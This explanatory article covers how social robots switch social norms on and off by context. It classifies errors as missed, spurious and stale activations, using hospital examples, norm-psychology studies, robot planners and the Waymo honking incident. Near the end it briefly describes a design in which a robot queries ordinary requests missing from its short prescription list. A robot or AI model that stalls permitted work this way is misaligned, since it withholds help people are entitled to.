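# When robots apply the wrong norms for the setting: missed, spurious and stale norm activations

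## How a robot switches norms on and off

Robots that work among people, such as delivery robots in hospitals and service robots in homes, need to follow many of the same social rules as the people around them. Most of these rules, which researchers call norms, hold only in certain settings, so a robot has to switch some on and others off as it moves between settings. People do this with little effort. DARPA's *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017), an announcement from the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gives the example of a phone that rings in a quiet library. The owner hurries to silence it, whispers into it, and then walks outside to continue the call in a normal voice. The norm of quiet applies only inside the library, so a person could go wrong by overlooking it there and disturbing the readers, or by still whispering once outside.

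A robot can make both mistakes. Describing them exactly requires a definition of a norm and an account of how a robot comes to apply one.

### Norms and the contexts they belong to

A norm is an instruction to do or not do an action in a given context, which enough members of a community follow and demand of each other. This is essentially the definition in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020). Getting in line to order coffee is a norm, because people do it and expect it of others. Putting milk in the coffee is only a widespread preference, because many people do it but do not demand it of anyone else. A norm need not involve punishment, and Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) point out in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that a community might have a norm that nobody has ever had to enforce.

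In their 2020 paper, Malle and colleagues write a norm as a tuple, that is, an ordered list of parts:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is the deontic operator ("deontic" means relating to duty), which marks the action as something to do or something to avoid. Its subscript f, the deontic force, is how strongly the community demands that its members follow the norm. P, the prevalence, is the extent to which they follow it. D can run along a continuum, for example from −1 for the strongest prohibitions, through 0 for permissions, to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. English has words for many points along it, from "suggested" to "required" and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and in several studies people largely agreed on how to order them.

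Suppose a hospital robot carries medication from a corridor into a patient's room. Medical care robots already deliver medications and lab samples, as Olson (2025) notes in the dissertation *A Formal Theory of Norms*, though they still lack social and moral competence. The 2020 paper includes two suitable norms: be quiet in a patient's room, and announce yourself when delivering medication there. The corridor might also have two norms of its own. The robot should sound a soft chime as it drives, so that people can step aside, and keep to the right. For the norm of quiet, S is the hospital, C is the patient's room and A is being quiet. The force might be +0.8, and the prevalence depends on how quiet people on the ward actually are.

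All four of these norms are prescriptions, which require the robot to do something. Prohibitions forbid something, such as photographing patients. In the 2019 scheme of Malle and colleagues, a prescription generates a goal, and the strength of the community's demand sets that goal's priority. A prohibition instead stops the robot from pursuing a goal if an action or consequence along the way is forbidden. So a robot that gets a prescription wrong tends to omit a required act or perform one that is uncalled for, while a robot that gets a prohibition wrong tends to do something it shouldn't or refuse without good reason.

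Deontic force matters most when norms conflict. A robot may have to break a moderate prohibition to obey a strong prescription, as a person might lie to save a life. The robot may have activated every norm correctly in such a case, even though its behavior looks like a lapse to an observer.

Context is harder to define than the other parts of the tuple. In *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025) surveyed robotics publications from 2012 to 2023 and identified 58 papers that used the term "social context" prominently, only four of which defined it. The survey's own definition covers every attribute of the agents, their environments and the associations between them that influences an interaction, which can include the robot's appearance. A narrower definition is enough for norm switching. Here, context is the combination of place, time, event, people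 present and roles that determines which norms apply. It can change while the robot stays in a patient's room, for example when a doctor walks in or the patient falls asleep.

The damage a misread context can do depends on how much norms differ between contexts. For the 2020 paper, Malle and colleagues showed each of 80 participants pictures of four everyday scenes, from a set of eight that included a library, a beach, a restaurant and a boardroom. Participants had a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do there or, in the other condition, what one is not allowed to do. The ten most common answers per scene in each condition gave 80 prescriptions and 80 prohibitions. Of these, 70 prescriptions and 37 prohibitions came up for one scene only. On average, a prohibition reappeared in only about one of the seven other scenes, and a prescription in hardly any. On these figures, a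 robot that applied the library's norms on the beach would get nearly all its prescriptions and most of its prohibitions wrong.

Neighboring settings such as a corridor and a patient's room probably differ less than the eight scenes did. Those scenes have little in common, and a norm counted as absent from a scene if it fell outside the top ten. In a second experiment, 100 participants judged directly whether a given norm fitted a scene. They recognized the scene's own prescriptions almost unanimously, but they also accepted about half of those borrowed from other scenes.

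### Two routes to an active norm set

A robot's active norm set consists of the norms it is applying at a given moment. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) explores two models of how a context activates its norms, and the 2019 paper sets out two corresponding designs for robots.

In one design, the robot classifies the whole context. It collects features from what it senses and already knows until one context is more likely than the others. It then activates all the norms stored for that context, which is called its context estimate. Malle and colleagues find it more plausible that the robot adds up the evidence into an overall likelihood than that it follows a strict checklist, so a patient's room could still count as one when a curtain hides the bed. The 2020 paper proposes storing the norms in a cube with contexts along one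 edge, actions along another and deontic operators along the third. The norms for one context are a slice of the cube, and any action missing from that slice counts as irrelevant there. A neural network could do the initial classification from photos or videos, with a dozen or so broad contexts such as the nurses' break room, the hallway and the patient's room.

In the other design, individual features, such as a chair, someone else's phone or a person giving a speech, each trigger their own norms, and the robot never decides what context it is in. This relies on the right features occurring together. For example, the norms triggered by a bed, a drip stand and a person lying down should add up to roughly the norms of a patient's room.

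It is unknown which of the two is closer to human psychology, but in a robot they should fail differently. If the robot classifies whole contexts, a single wrong label replaces the entire norm set, so its errors come in groups. If individual features trigger norms, a robot that overlooks a feature misses only the norms tied to it. But it may also apply bedside norms in a corridor when an orderly wheels a bed through, because it makes no overall judgment of the context that would prevent this. These predictions follow from the designs, not from measurements.

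A robot could also combine the two. It would guess the context from a few norms triggered by salient objects, then look for further features that tend to distinguish that context. Malle and colleagues suggest this might help robots recognize contexts. It might also entrench a wrong first guess if the robot mostly looks for features of the context it guessed.

In a Carnegie Mellon University master's thesis, *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems*, Krishnamoorthy (2019) arranges the tests for a context in a decision tree. In one example, the robot checks whether the hallway is on fire, then whether its owner is in the hallway, and then whether the owner is approaching the fire. If all three are true, the norm of protecting the owner from harm becomes active. The tree's intermediate nodes also have norms, so a robot that can see the fire but can't tell where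 its owner is can still start to put out the fire.

Research on software agents specifies when norms switch off as well as when they switch on. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, list an activation condition and a deactivation condition among the standard components of a norm. Their example is a rule against littering in a plaza, which activates when an agent enters the plaza and deactivates when it leaves. Krishnamoorthy also gives every norm both conditions. The robot keeps an explicit set of active norms, which can change from one state to the next. It has a precomputed policy for each set, which determines the best action, and it switches policies when the set changes.

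The scheme assumes, however, that the robot can read the relevant facts about its state directly and so always knows whether a norm's conditions hold. But a hospital robot has to infer from its sensors whether it has passed through a door, and most problems with norm switching start in that inference.

### A working system: from laser scan to refusal

*An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures* (Jackson, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built at the Colorado School of Mines that handles every step from sensor input to refusing a command. The system classifies whole contexts and equates a context with a place.

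First, a laser scanner called a lidar measures distances in all directions and produces a 3D point cloud. A place-recognition module divides the cloud into small blocks, called voxels, and extracts several types of features from each. The module has learned in training how much weight to give each type of feature and each voxel. It outputs a single label, such as "corridor".

The system uses an existing robot architecture, DIARC, in which a component called the goal manager selects the robot's actions. Whenever the goal manager needs a new plan, it reads the current label and sends it to a separate task planner as a fact about the starting situation, such as in(corridor). The planner gets no newer label until the next request, so if the setting changes in the middle of a plan, the plan is still based on the old label.

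The norms reach the planner as constraints. A norm links a context C to a state or action x that is forbidden or obligatory there, and the planner checks it at every step k of the plan:

- x forbidden in C: for every k, not (C holds at k and x holds at k)
- x obligatory in C: for every k, not (C holds at k and x fails to hold at k)

A plan is acceptable only if the robot never breaks the norm while it is in the context. The second form is stricter than it may look. If "has announced itself" is obligatory in a patient's room, it must already be true at the first step inside, so the hospital robot would have to announce itself at the door.

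The planner combines the goal, the available actions and the norms into one large logical formula and searches for a plan that makes all of it true, so any plan it finds obeys the norms. If no such plan exists, the planner identifies the reason by returning an "unsatisfiable core", a minimal set of goals, norms and action requirements that cannot all hold together.

All the norms stay in the planner's description of the world, each with its context built in as a condition, so strictly speaking, no part of this system turns a norm on. The in(...) fact determines which norms have any effect, and the active norm set consists of those whose context matches it.

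Jackson and colleagues tested the system in a scenario set in a corridor, a lab, a washroom and a study room of a university building. In each place, the robot is told to report the occupants. To do this, it must make a noise to get people's attention, then take a picture of the room, and then report. The only norm forbids taking a picture in the washroom.

In the corridor, the lab and the study room, the planner returned the three steps. In the washroom, it returned no plan and reported only that taking a picture is incompatible with being there. The order of the steps matters because the first, making a noise, breaks no norm, even in a washroom. A robot that checked only its next action would have made the noise and drawn everyone's attention before reaching the step it could not take. Because the planner checks every step in advance, the system can reject the command before the robot acts.

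The test was modest. The researchers played back recorded point clouds to avoid gathering students during the COVID-19 pandemic. The system computed plans but did not execute them, and turning the unsatisfiable core into a spoken refusal was left to future work. Human operators had specified the norm and the contexts in advance, and the place labels were fixed. The test therefore shows that a correct label can lead to the right decision, but it does not measure what happens when the label is wrong.

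Judging from the design, if the module had labeled the washroom a corridor, the planner would probably have accepted the three-step plan, including the picture. The constraint refers to the label, and the planner has no other information about the room. It would have detected no conflict and reported no error, and the robot would have taken the picture.

### Comparing the active norms with the right ones

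A robot makes an error in norm switching when its active norm set, On, differs from Due, the set of norms that should be active. Under the simple test in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), a norm is relevant to a situation if the situation satisfies the norm's condition. Due contains all the community's norms that pass this test when it uses the true facts rather than the robot's estimate of them. Missed activations are the norms in Due but not in On, and spurious activations are those in On but not in Due.

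| Error | Definition | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Missed activation | A norm applies but is not in the active norm set. | The robot hands over the medication without announcing itself. |
| Spurious activation | A norm is in the active norm set but does not apply. | On its first drive of the day, the robot mistakes the corridor for a patient's room and keeps quiet. |
| Stale activation | A spurious activation in which the norm did apply earlier and the robot has not switched it off. | The robot enters the patient's room and goes on chiming. |
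| Early release | The robot switches a norm off while it still applies, which leaves the norm missed. | At the bedside, the robot drops the norm of quiet as if it had already left. |

Every stale activation is thus also spurious, and every early release produces a missed activation. Telling a stale norm from any other spurious norm requires a record of which norms applied before and what the robot did with them, because the two look the same at any single moment.

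A single oversight can cause both stale and missed norms. Suppose the hospital robot rolls from the corridor into the patient's room and does not register the change. On still contains the chime and keeping to the right, but Due now contains being quiet and announcing oneself. The two corridor norms have become stale and the two room norms are missed. In general, when a robot does not notice that its context has changed, the norms that belong only to the old context become stale, those that belong only to the new one are missed, and those that the two contexts share remain correct. Both kinds of error therefore occur unless one context's norms include all the norms of the other.

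The robot makes two errors here, though the patient experiences them as one, a noisy machine in a quiet room. The stale norm makes the robot chime, and because the robot missed the norm of quiet, it has no conflict to resolve. If it had recognized the bed and activated the norm of quiet while the chime norm stayed on, the two norms would have conflicted, and the robot could have used their deontic force to decide in favor of quiet.

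The robot can also make the opposite mistake and register a change that has not occurred, which produces a different pair of errors. If it is at the bedside and wrongly concludes that it is back in the corridor, it releases the norm of quiet too early and starts to chime. The chime is spurious but not stale, because the robot had correctly switched it off at the door.

Some failures that look similar fall outside these definitions. A robot may have the right norms active but give them the wrong deontic force. In an example from Malle and colleagues' 2020 paper, a robot ranks entering a patient's room through an open door above announcing itself, although the announcement has the higher priority. Both actions are in its norm set, and only their ranking is wrong. A norm may also be out of date because the community has given it up. Krishnamoorthy gives deactivated and revoked norms different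 statuses, since a deactivated norm will apply again the next time the robot enters the setting and a revoked one will not.

Comparing On with Due is easiest when the robot keeps an explicit list of norms. Many current planners are AI models that take in text and images, and their active norms can only be inferred from what they do. Sometimes the model is at least given the norms in writing. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for household robots, gives the model the household's rules for a simulated week. One edition, about a family celebrating the Korean Lunar New Year, tests whether the model follows norms given to it explicitly. The model must still work out which rules apply at a given moment.

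*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models in 550 simulated everyday scenes. In each scene, the robot could reach an ordinary goal by either following or breaking an unstated norm, such as by crossing a road at the crosswalk or somewhere else. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and complied with the norm in 24.7%. Compliance rose when the researchers named the general type of norm, and rose further when they stated the rule itself. Many of the failures therefore look like missed activations, because the models were able to follow the norm but had not applied it. Behavior alone cannot prove this, since a model may also recognize a norm and put the goal first. The study found that such trade-offs became more prominent among the remaining failures as the guidance became more explicit.

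## Missed activations: failing to notice a new setting

A robot that misses a norm has no reason to stop, so it carries on with its task and gives no sign of the error. The first to notice may be someone nearby. In the hospital, that could be a patient who finds the robot at the bedside without having heard it announce itself.

Several faults can cause a missed activation. The robot's sensors may not pick up the cue that marks the new setting, or the robot may detect the cue but draw the wrong conclusion from it. It may have no label for the setting at all. Even if the label is right, the norms stored under it may be incomplete. If the norms are complete, the robot may still fail to compare a prohibition with the action it is about to take. A bystander who sees a single incident often can't tell which of these faults caused it.

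### Cues that never reach the robot

Some changes of setting barely alter what a robot measures. When a patient falls asleep, the bed, the walls and the drip stand stay where they are, so a lidar, which records only distances, returns almost the same point cloud. The robot therefore keeps its context estimate, follows its norm of announcing itself at full volume, and wakes the patient. The lidar would also miss the end of visiting hours or a handwritten sign on the door.

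Cues also go missing because real surroundings are messy. In *Context Matters*, Mohamed, Lemaignan and colleagues describe a week in which a robot answered visitors' questions in a university library foyer while a camera and a microphone recorded them. The team could use 32 of the 90 interactions. They dropped the rest because visitors wore face masks, the sound was missing, the session was incomplete or the surroundings were too noisy. A working robot can't discard such interactions and has to act on whatever cues remain.

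### Cues that the robot misreads

Suppose the place-recognition module in the washroom test described earlier outputs "corridor". Then in(washroom) is false at every step of the plan, so the robot satisfies the ban on taking pictures there no matter what it photographs. The planner reasons correctly from the wrong location and approves the picture. The people turn toward the noise the robot makes to get their attention, and it photographs them. This result follows from the form of the constraint, not from an experiment.

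It is harder to establish how often robots misread a setting, and the early measurements need careful reading. For *Social Context Perception for Mobile Robots* (2015), Nigam and Riek sent a wheeled robot up to people in a student center and a library to ask whether it could interrupt them. Classifiers had to identify whether the robot was in a place for studying, dining or waiting (labeled a "lobby") from the ten seconds of video and sound before each encounter. The researchers trained the classifiers on 60 encounters and tested them on 109 others, using one frame per second.

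The best classifier chose the correct one of three labels for 78.07% of the test frames. Always answering "lobby" would have scored 74.3%, because 810 of the 1,090 test frames came from lobbies. The classifier got 41 more frames right than that, and since each encounter supplied ten frames, the difference could come from just four or five encounters. The best classifier that used only sound scored 74.31%, the same as always answering "lobby". The researchers also had the classifiers predict whether an interruption was appropriate. The best score was 70.64%, which is what a classifier would get by labeling every test frame inappropriate.

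Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how many norms a robot misses. A robot that always answered "lobby" would be right about three times in four but miss every norm that belongs only to study areas or dining areas. Reporting how often the robot recognizes each setting separately would be more useful.

The classifiers also did much better on familiar material. One reached 99% in cross-validation on the first 60 encounters, training on some of their frames and being tested on the rest, but 60.36% on the new encounters. Frames a second apart look much alike, so if frames from one encounter were in both the training and test sets, the classifier could have recognized the encounter rather than the setting.

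Mohamed and colleagues measured directly what a wrong label costs, though on a different task. Their system had to judge from visitors' faces whether the library robot had just behaved appropriately. By design, the robot gave unhelpful answers, such as that the books were on the shelves, and two people marked the moments when it failed. GPT-4(V), a model that takes in images, described how a visitor's expression was changing. A second model turned the description into a vector e, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and did the same for two reference sentences. Both sentences placed the robot at a library reception desk, but r_app called the interaction socially appropriate and r_inapp called it inappropriate. The system then computed

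score = d(e, r_inapp) − d(e, r_app)

where d is the distance between two vectors. A positive score meant "appropriate". The researchers kept the recordings and changed only the setting that the two sentences named. F1, in the table, is a score that combines how many of a system's detections are right with how many of the real cases it finds.

| Setting named | F1 | Inappropriate moments detected (of 239) | Appropriate moments wrongly flagged (of 721) |
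|---|---|---|---|
| Library (correct) | 79% | 182 | 152 |
| Museum | 64% | 191 | 263 |
| Funeral | 56% | 67 | 283 |
| Giving bad news | 53% | 87 | 326 |

With the museum label, which is wrong but close to the correct one, the system still detected most of the robot's failures and mainly produced more false alarms. With the funeral label, it missed 172 of the 239 failures, probably because an unhappy face fits a funeral. In a separate test on posed expressions, descriptions of sadness scored as more appropriate and descriptions of happiness as less appropriate when the reference sentences mentioned bad news.

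A robot that mislabels its setting may miss a norm and then misread the faces of the people it has offended. The evidence comes from only 32 interactions, and the researchers assumed that visitors' expressions reflected the robot's failures.

### Settings that the robot has no label for

A classifier with a fixed list of labels has to choose one even when none fits. Nigam and Riek's classifier would have had to label a memorial service in the student center as studying, dining or waiting. A hospital robot may come to a room where a family has gathered around a patient who has just died. If the closest label it has is "patient's room", it will enter quietly, announce itself and offer the evening medication, which would suit an ordinary visit but is badly out of place here.

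*Context-aware Social Robot Navigation* (Haarslev, Juel and colleagues, 2021) compares two programs that plan a robot's path by assigning a penalty to each point on the floor. The existing program, a widely available open-source package, raises the penalty around each person but has no concept of a group of people in conversation. When two people stood on either side of the robot's route, the path with the lowest total penalty ran between them. The robot took it in all ten trials, and each time it came within 1.2 meters of someone, the researchers' limit for personal space. Its closest approach averaged 0.76 meters.

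The researchers' own program looks for people within three meters of each other and considers them more likely to be a group if they face each other or look toward the same point. It then penalizes routes through the space between them. With this program, the robot drove around the pair in all ten trials and never entered anyone's personal space. The programs differed less when a person stood alone, a case that both can represent. The existing program intruded in 14 of 30 trials and the new one in 4.

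The experiment used one hallway and three test subjects, and the researchers had told the robot in advance that its overall context was to avoid people. It therefore shows the value of having a category, but does not test whether a robot can recognize an unfamiliar setting. A failure to recognize the setting would be easy to mistake for rudeness or poor steering, but the existing program had detected both people and was keeping as far from each as the gap allowed.

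### Norm sets with gaps

A robot may identify a setting correctly and still lack one of the norms that apply there. For example, its stored norms for a patient's room might include being quiet and announcing itself, but not waiting outside while the curtain is drawn. The robot would then behave well in most respects but repeat the same mistake across visits. A robot that has mislabeled the room tends to make several errors at once.

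Gaps can arise when designers compile norms by asking people to list them. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, measured how much such lists contain and how far they agree. Their generation task had 119 participants. It appears to be the experiment described earlier, in which 80 people typed the norms for scenes from a set of eight, with an added third group that answered about permissions.

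People listed an average of 6.37 prescriptions per scene but only 4.95 prohibitions, and they agreed less about the prohibitions. On average, 37% of participants named a given top-ten prescription for a scene, compared with 27% for a top-ten prohibition. At these rates, five independent informants would all omit a typical prescription about 10% of the time and a typical prohibition about 21% of the time. A norm set built from a handful of interviews is therefore likely to miss prohibitions more often than prescriptions.

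As in the 2020 paper, the top-ten prescriptions were unique to one scene far more often than the top-ten prohibitions (87.5% against 48.8%). The researchers repeated the task with 120 people per type of norm, half as much time per scene and the word "forbidden" in place of "not allowed". Prohibitions were again fewer, less agreed upon and less specific to one scene. Designers could fill some gaps with prohibitions that recur across scenes, since these are reasonable candidates for a new scene. Applying them everywhere by default would reduce misses but make the robot apply more norms where they don't belong.

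A robot can also draw its norms from a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and is trained on a great deal of human writing. *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark built on first-person video, tests whether such models understand the norms of a filmed situation. The models performed worse than people despite strong visual recognition. Most of their errors were in judging which behavior made sense under the situation's norms and which norm took priority. Recognizing the place is thus less of an obstacle than it was for Nigam and Riek, and more of the difficulty now lies in inferring the norms from the scene. The 2026 NormAct results described earlier are consistent with this, since leading models complied more often once the researchers stated the norm.

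EgoNormia also tests a retrieval method that gives the model relevant stored material before it answers. This improved results even on kinds of video that the stored material did not cover. However, the benchmark's clips all come from one collection, and they have no sound, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would notice a norm that depends on a ringing phone or a lowered voice.

### What people call to mind in a place

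People forget to list many norms that they readily accept when shown them. Malle and colleagues found this in a second experiment, the recognition task, which also measured how quickly norms come to mind. They kept data from 322 people, who saw the same scenes, each followed by 14 actions in random order. Seven were "local", meaning they came from answers given for that scene in the generation task, and seven came from other scenes. Participants pressed a key to say whether each norm applied, for example whether one is supposed to swim here.

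| | Said yes to local norms | Said yes to borrowed norms | Time to say yes, local | Time to say yes, borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 95% | 51% | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms |
| Prohibitions | 83% | 68% | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms |

To compare how well people told local norms from borrowed ones, the researchers used d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

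H is the share of local norms that a person accepts, and F is the share of borrowed norms that they accept. z converts each share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell local norms from borrowed ones. The average d′ was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions.

Malle and colleagues take the response times to mean that a scene activates its prescriptions as soon as it appears, so people only have to match a local action to something already in mind. They suggest that prohibitions come to mind only when a person considers the action. That would explain why people answered slowly about all prohibitions and were no faster on local ones. Local prohibitions were actually slower, but an ongoing replication with new scenes found no difference. The negative wording doesn't explain the delay, because people also answered questions with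 "forbidden" more slowly than any question about prescriptions or permissions.

The low d′ for prohibitions is weaker evidence than the slow answers and the lower acceptance of local prohibitions. d′ counts every yes to a borrowed norm as an error, but prohibitions recur so often that some borrowed ones may apply in the new scene. Malle and colleagues believe that people have genuine difficulty telling local prohibitions from borrowed ones, but their analysis can't fully separate the two explanations.

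Older research went further and proposed that places can trigger the behavior itself. For *The Silence of the Library* (2003), Aarts and Dijksterhuis showed 50 students a picture of either a library or an empty railway platform. Everyone who saw the platform, and some of those who saw the library, expected to visit the place afterwards. The students then had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Those expecting to visit the library recognized words such as "quiet" and "whisper" in 524 milliseconds on average, compared with 568 for those who had only looked at the library picture and 578 for those who had seen the platform.

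In a second experiment, 69 students read words aloud after the same preparation. Those expecting to visit the library spoke at about 83.2 decibels, and the other two groups at about 84.5. The picture of the library had no detectable effect on its own in either experiment. If these findings hold, people activate a place's norms when they intend to act there, so someone who is only walking past a library may not speak more quietly.

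These findings call for caution, partly because the groups were small, with about 17 students each in the first experiment and 23 in the second. Aarts and Dijksterhuis also supported their reasoning with studies in which a reminder of a social group appeared to change people's behavior, and several of those results have not held up. In the best known, students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, failed to reproduce this effect with automatic timing and a larger sample. In a second experiment, they found it only when the experimenters expected it.

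Dijksterhuis's earlier results have a mixed record too. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a 1998 study he led had already tested the old-age effect and found it small and not statistically significant. He also reported in 1998 that thinking about a professor improves performance on an intelligence test, but nine later experiments failed to replicate this, according to Scientific American's *Disputed Results a Fresh Blow for Social Psychology*. The library study was less exposed to experimenters' expectations than the walking study, because a computer gave the instructions and recorded the voices, but that doesn't make up for its small groups.

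The follow-up studies offer little independent support. *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments* (Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers, 2003) examined whether the library effect depends on how much a person tends to conform, but two of the three researchers had run the original study. *Silence and Table Manners* (Joly, Stapel and Lindenberg, 2008) reported that a place's norms become more relevant when people expect to go there and when the place shows signs of human presence, such as a glass of wine on a table.

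University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) reports that investigators later established that Diederik Stapel, one of the three, had committed fraud in 55 publications. Joly and Stapel's *Staff, miter, book, share* (2009), a closely related study of how cues activate norms in children, now carries a retraction notice. The 2008 paper appeared in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Funder's *PSPB Articles by Authors With Retracted Articles at PSPB or Other Journals* (2014) reported that the legitimacy of many of that journal's unretracted papers by Stapel and two other psychologists was unknown.

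Stapel had no part in the 2003 library study, and a failed replication of one effect doesn't disprove another. Still, the claim that a place changes behavior automatically is too uncertain to base a robot's design on. The response times measured by Malle and colleagues are a firmer basis, because they come from a much larger sample and relying on them means assuming only that norms come to mind.

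### Prohibitions that the robot never checks

A robot can recognize a washroom and have a stored norm against taking pictures there, yet still take one if it never compares the norm with its plan. The command in the washroom test was to report the occupants, and no norm forbids reporting. Taking the picture is a step within the plan, so a robot that checked only the command would overlook it. The same could happen if the norm is worded as "taking a picture" but the robot's list of actions has the same act under "scanning the room". The people present would see the robot follow the other courtesies as it enters and then take a picture.

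The recognition task suggests a way to organize these checks. A robot could activate a setting's prescriptions on entry and look up the relevant prohibitions each time it considers an action. This is an inference, since the experiments tested people rather than robots. Malle and colleagues argue that it would be inefficient for a place to call up prohibitions on things nobody there was going to do. Some beaches need an explicit rule against nudity because it is a real possibility there, but no beach needs one against murder. A robot with a few dozen stored norms can simply check them all at every step, as the planner in the washroom test does. The argument is stronger for a robot that has thousands of norms or must query a language model about each one.

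A robot that fails to activate a prohibition when it enters a setting can still activate it later, when it considers the forbidden action, provided it has the right label by then. Prescriptions lack this reminder, because a robot that has forgotten to announce itself may never consider any action that would prompt it to do so. Recognizing the setting on arrival therefore matters most for prescriptions, while prohibitions depend more on a check that covers every step of the plan.

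Dangerous places may be an exception. Malle and colleagues suspect that such places activate more prohibitions and that people agree on them more, but they studied eight everyday scenes, which don't settle the question. It would be safer for a robot to activate the prohibitions as well before it enters a hospital's MRI room, where a metal object can become a projectile.

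## Spurious activations: applying norms where they do not belong

A robot can miss fewer norms by activating them early and on weak evidence, but it will then apply some where they don't belong. People also seem to overextend norms, since they often accepted borrowed ones in the recognition task. Norms that were correct earlier but stayed active are a separate problem with different causes.

### Features that trigger a norm on their own

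In the magazine ERCIM News, Ribino and Lodato describe a robot that has to collect a packet from a post office. It has norms to greet people it meets, to say "I'm sorry" if it bumps into someone, and to give up its seat to the elderly. When the robot bumps into someone, the apology norm becomes active and the robot adds an apology to its plan. Later it sits on a free chair. When an older person arrives, the seat norm becomes active and the robot changes its plan again to offer the seat.

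These norms follow the feature-based design described earlier, in which the robot makes no overall judgment of the setting that could stop a norm from activating. They can be reused in other settings, and the seat norm would work equally well on a bus. But if an older person's arrival is the only trigger, the robot will give up its seat to a gray-haired clerk who has come to start a shift, or to a customer with five empty chairs to choose from. If it infers a bump from a contact sensor alone, it may apologize when it has only bumped into furniture. These examples are inferred from the design, because the article presents a scenario and does not test for misfires.

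As a possible safeguard, the robot also represents what people expect of it, and may decide not to follow a norm when nobody expects it to. The clerk doesn't expect a seat, but the robot can only infer that if it considers the uniform, the counter and the time of day, which the trigger allowed it to ignore.

Vision-language models make a similar error. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *HomeGuard* that such models may flag any microwave as hazardous, even though heating food in one is dangerous in a metal bowl but not in a ceramic one. They trained a model to mark the objects involved in a task, and any nearby objects that could make it dangerous, before giving a verdict. The smaller of their two models wrongly flagged 22% of safe scenes, compared with 42% when it was trained without rewards for marking the right objects. Both versions caught about 90% of the hazardous scenes, which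 suggests that many of the false alarms came from attention to the wrong objects and that reducing false alarms need not cause more misses.

### Cues that resemble the real one

A hospital robot may announce itself to a training manikin in a bed. The norm is suitable for patients, but the robot has applied it to something that only looks like one.

The same thing can happen when much more is at stake. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) had leading AI models control a two-armed robot at a table with a knife, a loaf of bread and a baby doll, and told them to stab the thing that wasn't the bread. In the main set of trials on the physical robot, the models refused 70 of 118 times, 69 of them before moving. They based 35 of those 69 refusals on the possibility that the doll was a real infant, and another 22 on what stabbing a doll represents.

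A spurious activation doesn't always lead to the wrong behavior. The norm against injuring a child does not apply to a doll, so its activation in the 35 refusals was, strictly speaking, spurious. The refusals were still reasonable, because a model that can't rule out an infant should not pick up the knife. The benchmark also counts refusal as the right outcome.

### Conditions that are too broad

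A robot may perceive everything correctly and still apply a norm in the wrong place because its designers left something out of the activation condition. This happened in San Francisco in the summer of 2024, when Waymo's driverless taxis kept people awake by honking at each other at all hours in a lot where they parked and recharged between rides. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports that the problem began on July 28. In ABC7 Chicago's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024), one neighbor says the noise first woke him at around 4 a.m.

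Waymo attributed the honking to software meant to prevent low-speed crashes, which honks when another vehicle backs too close to the car. On a street, this can alert a distracted driver. In the lot, the other vehicle was usually another Waymo, whose sensors cover all directions and which has no driver to alert. The cars applied a road-safety rule in the lot because the rule covered any vehicle that came too close, whether or not a person was driving it. Waymo's explanation doesn't involve any sensor error.

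NewsNation reports that engineers updated the software at least twice, but the honking returned. A resident who livestreamed the lot noticed that the honking got worse when the cars bunched up or when their queue reached into the street. A car at the end of that queue may well need its horn, so a rule that silenced cars near the depot could have caused missed activations. A rule that let cars honk only at vehicles with human drivers would fit the purpose of honking better, but the car would have to recognize a human driver.

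Rules for indoor robots have the same weakness. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) points out that the same hallway may call for different driving when crowded, when empty and during an emergency. A robot with a fixed rule to drive slowly in hallways would waste time when they are empty and could hold people up in an evacuation. The paper proposes a system in which a vision-language model continuously derives the rules from camera images. This avoids fixed conditions, but the robot depends on the model's judgment of each scene.

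Defaults can also be too broad. Malle and colleagues (2019) suggest that a robot could compare each goal with the prescriptions for its setting and ask for clarification if the goal isn't among them. This check is sensible if the list of prescriptions is complete, but a robot with a short list would query ordinary requests just because nobody had written them down.

### When a low threshold pays

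Some spurious activations are the price of avoiding misses. Suppose a robot estimates the probability p that it is in a context where a norm applies. A needless activation costs s and a miss costs m. The expected costs are then:

- if the robot activates the norm: (1 − p) × s
- if it does not: p × m

Activation pays when the first cost is lower than the second, which is the case when

p > s / (s + m)

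If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless activation, the robot should apply the norm whenever the probability that the norm applies is above 1/51, or about 2%. This means it should apply the norm even when it is 97% sure that it is in a setting where the norm doesn't apply.

Because most settings are rare, a robot that follows this rule will often be wrong when it activates a norm. Suppose it enters 1,000 rooms, of which 20 are washrooms where it must not take pictures. Its detector recognizes 95% of the washrooms and mistakes 5% of the other rooms for washrooms. The robot then applies the no-pictures norm correctly in 19 rooms and wrongly in 49.

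| | Washrooms (20) | Other rooms (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition activated | 19 | 49 |
| Prohibition not activated | 1 | 931 |

The robot activates the prohibition 68 times, and 49 of those activations, or 72%, are spurious. The detector is still useful because, with the penalties above, the robot's errors add up to 99 (49 for the spurious activations and 50 for the miss), compared with 1,000 if it never activated the prohibition and 980 if it always did. After an alarm, the probability of a washroom is 19 in 68, or 28%, far above the 2% threshold.

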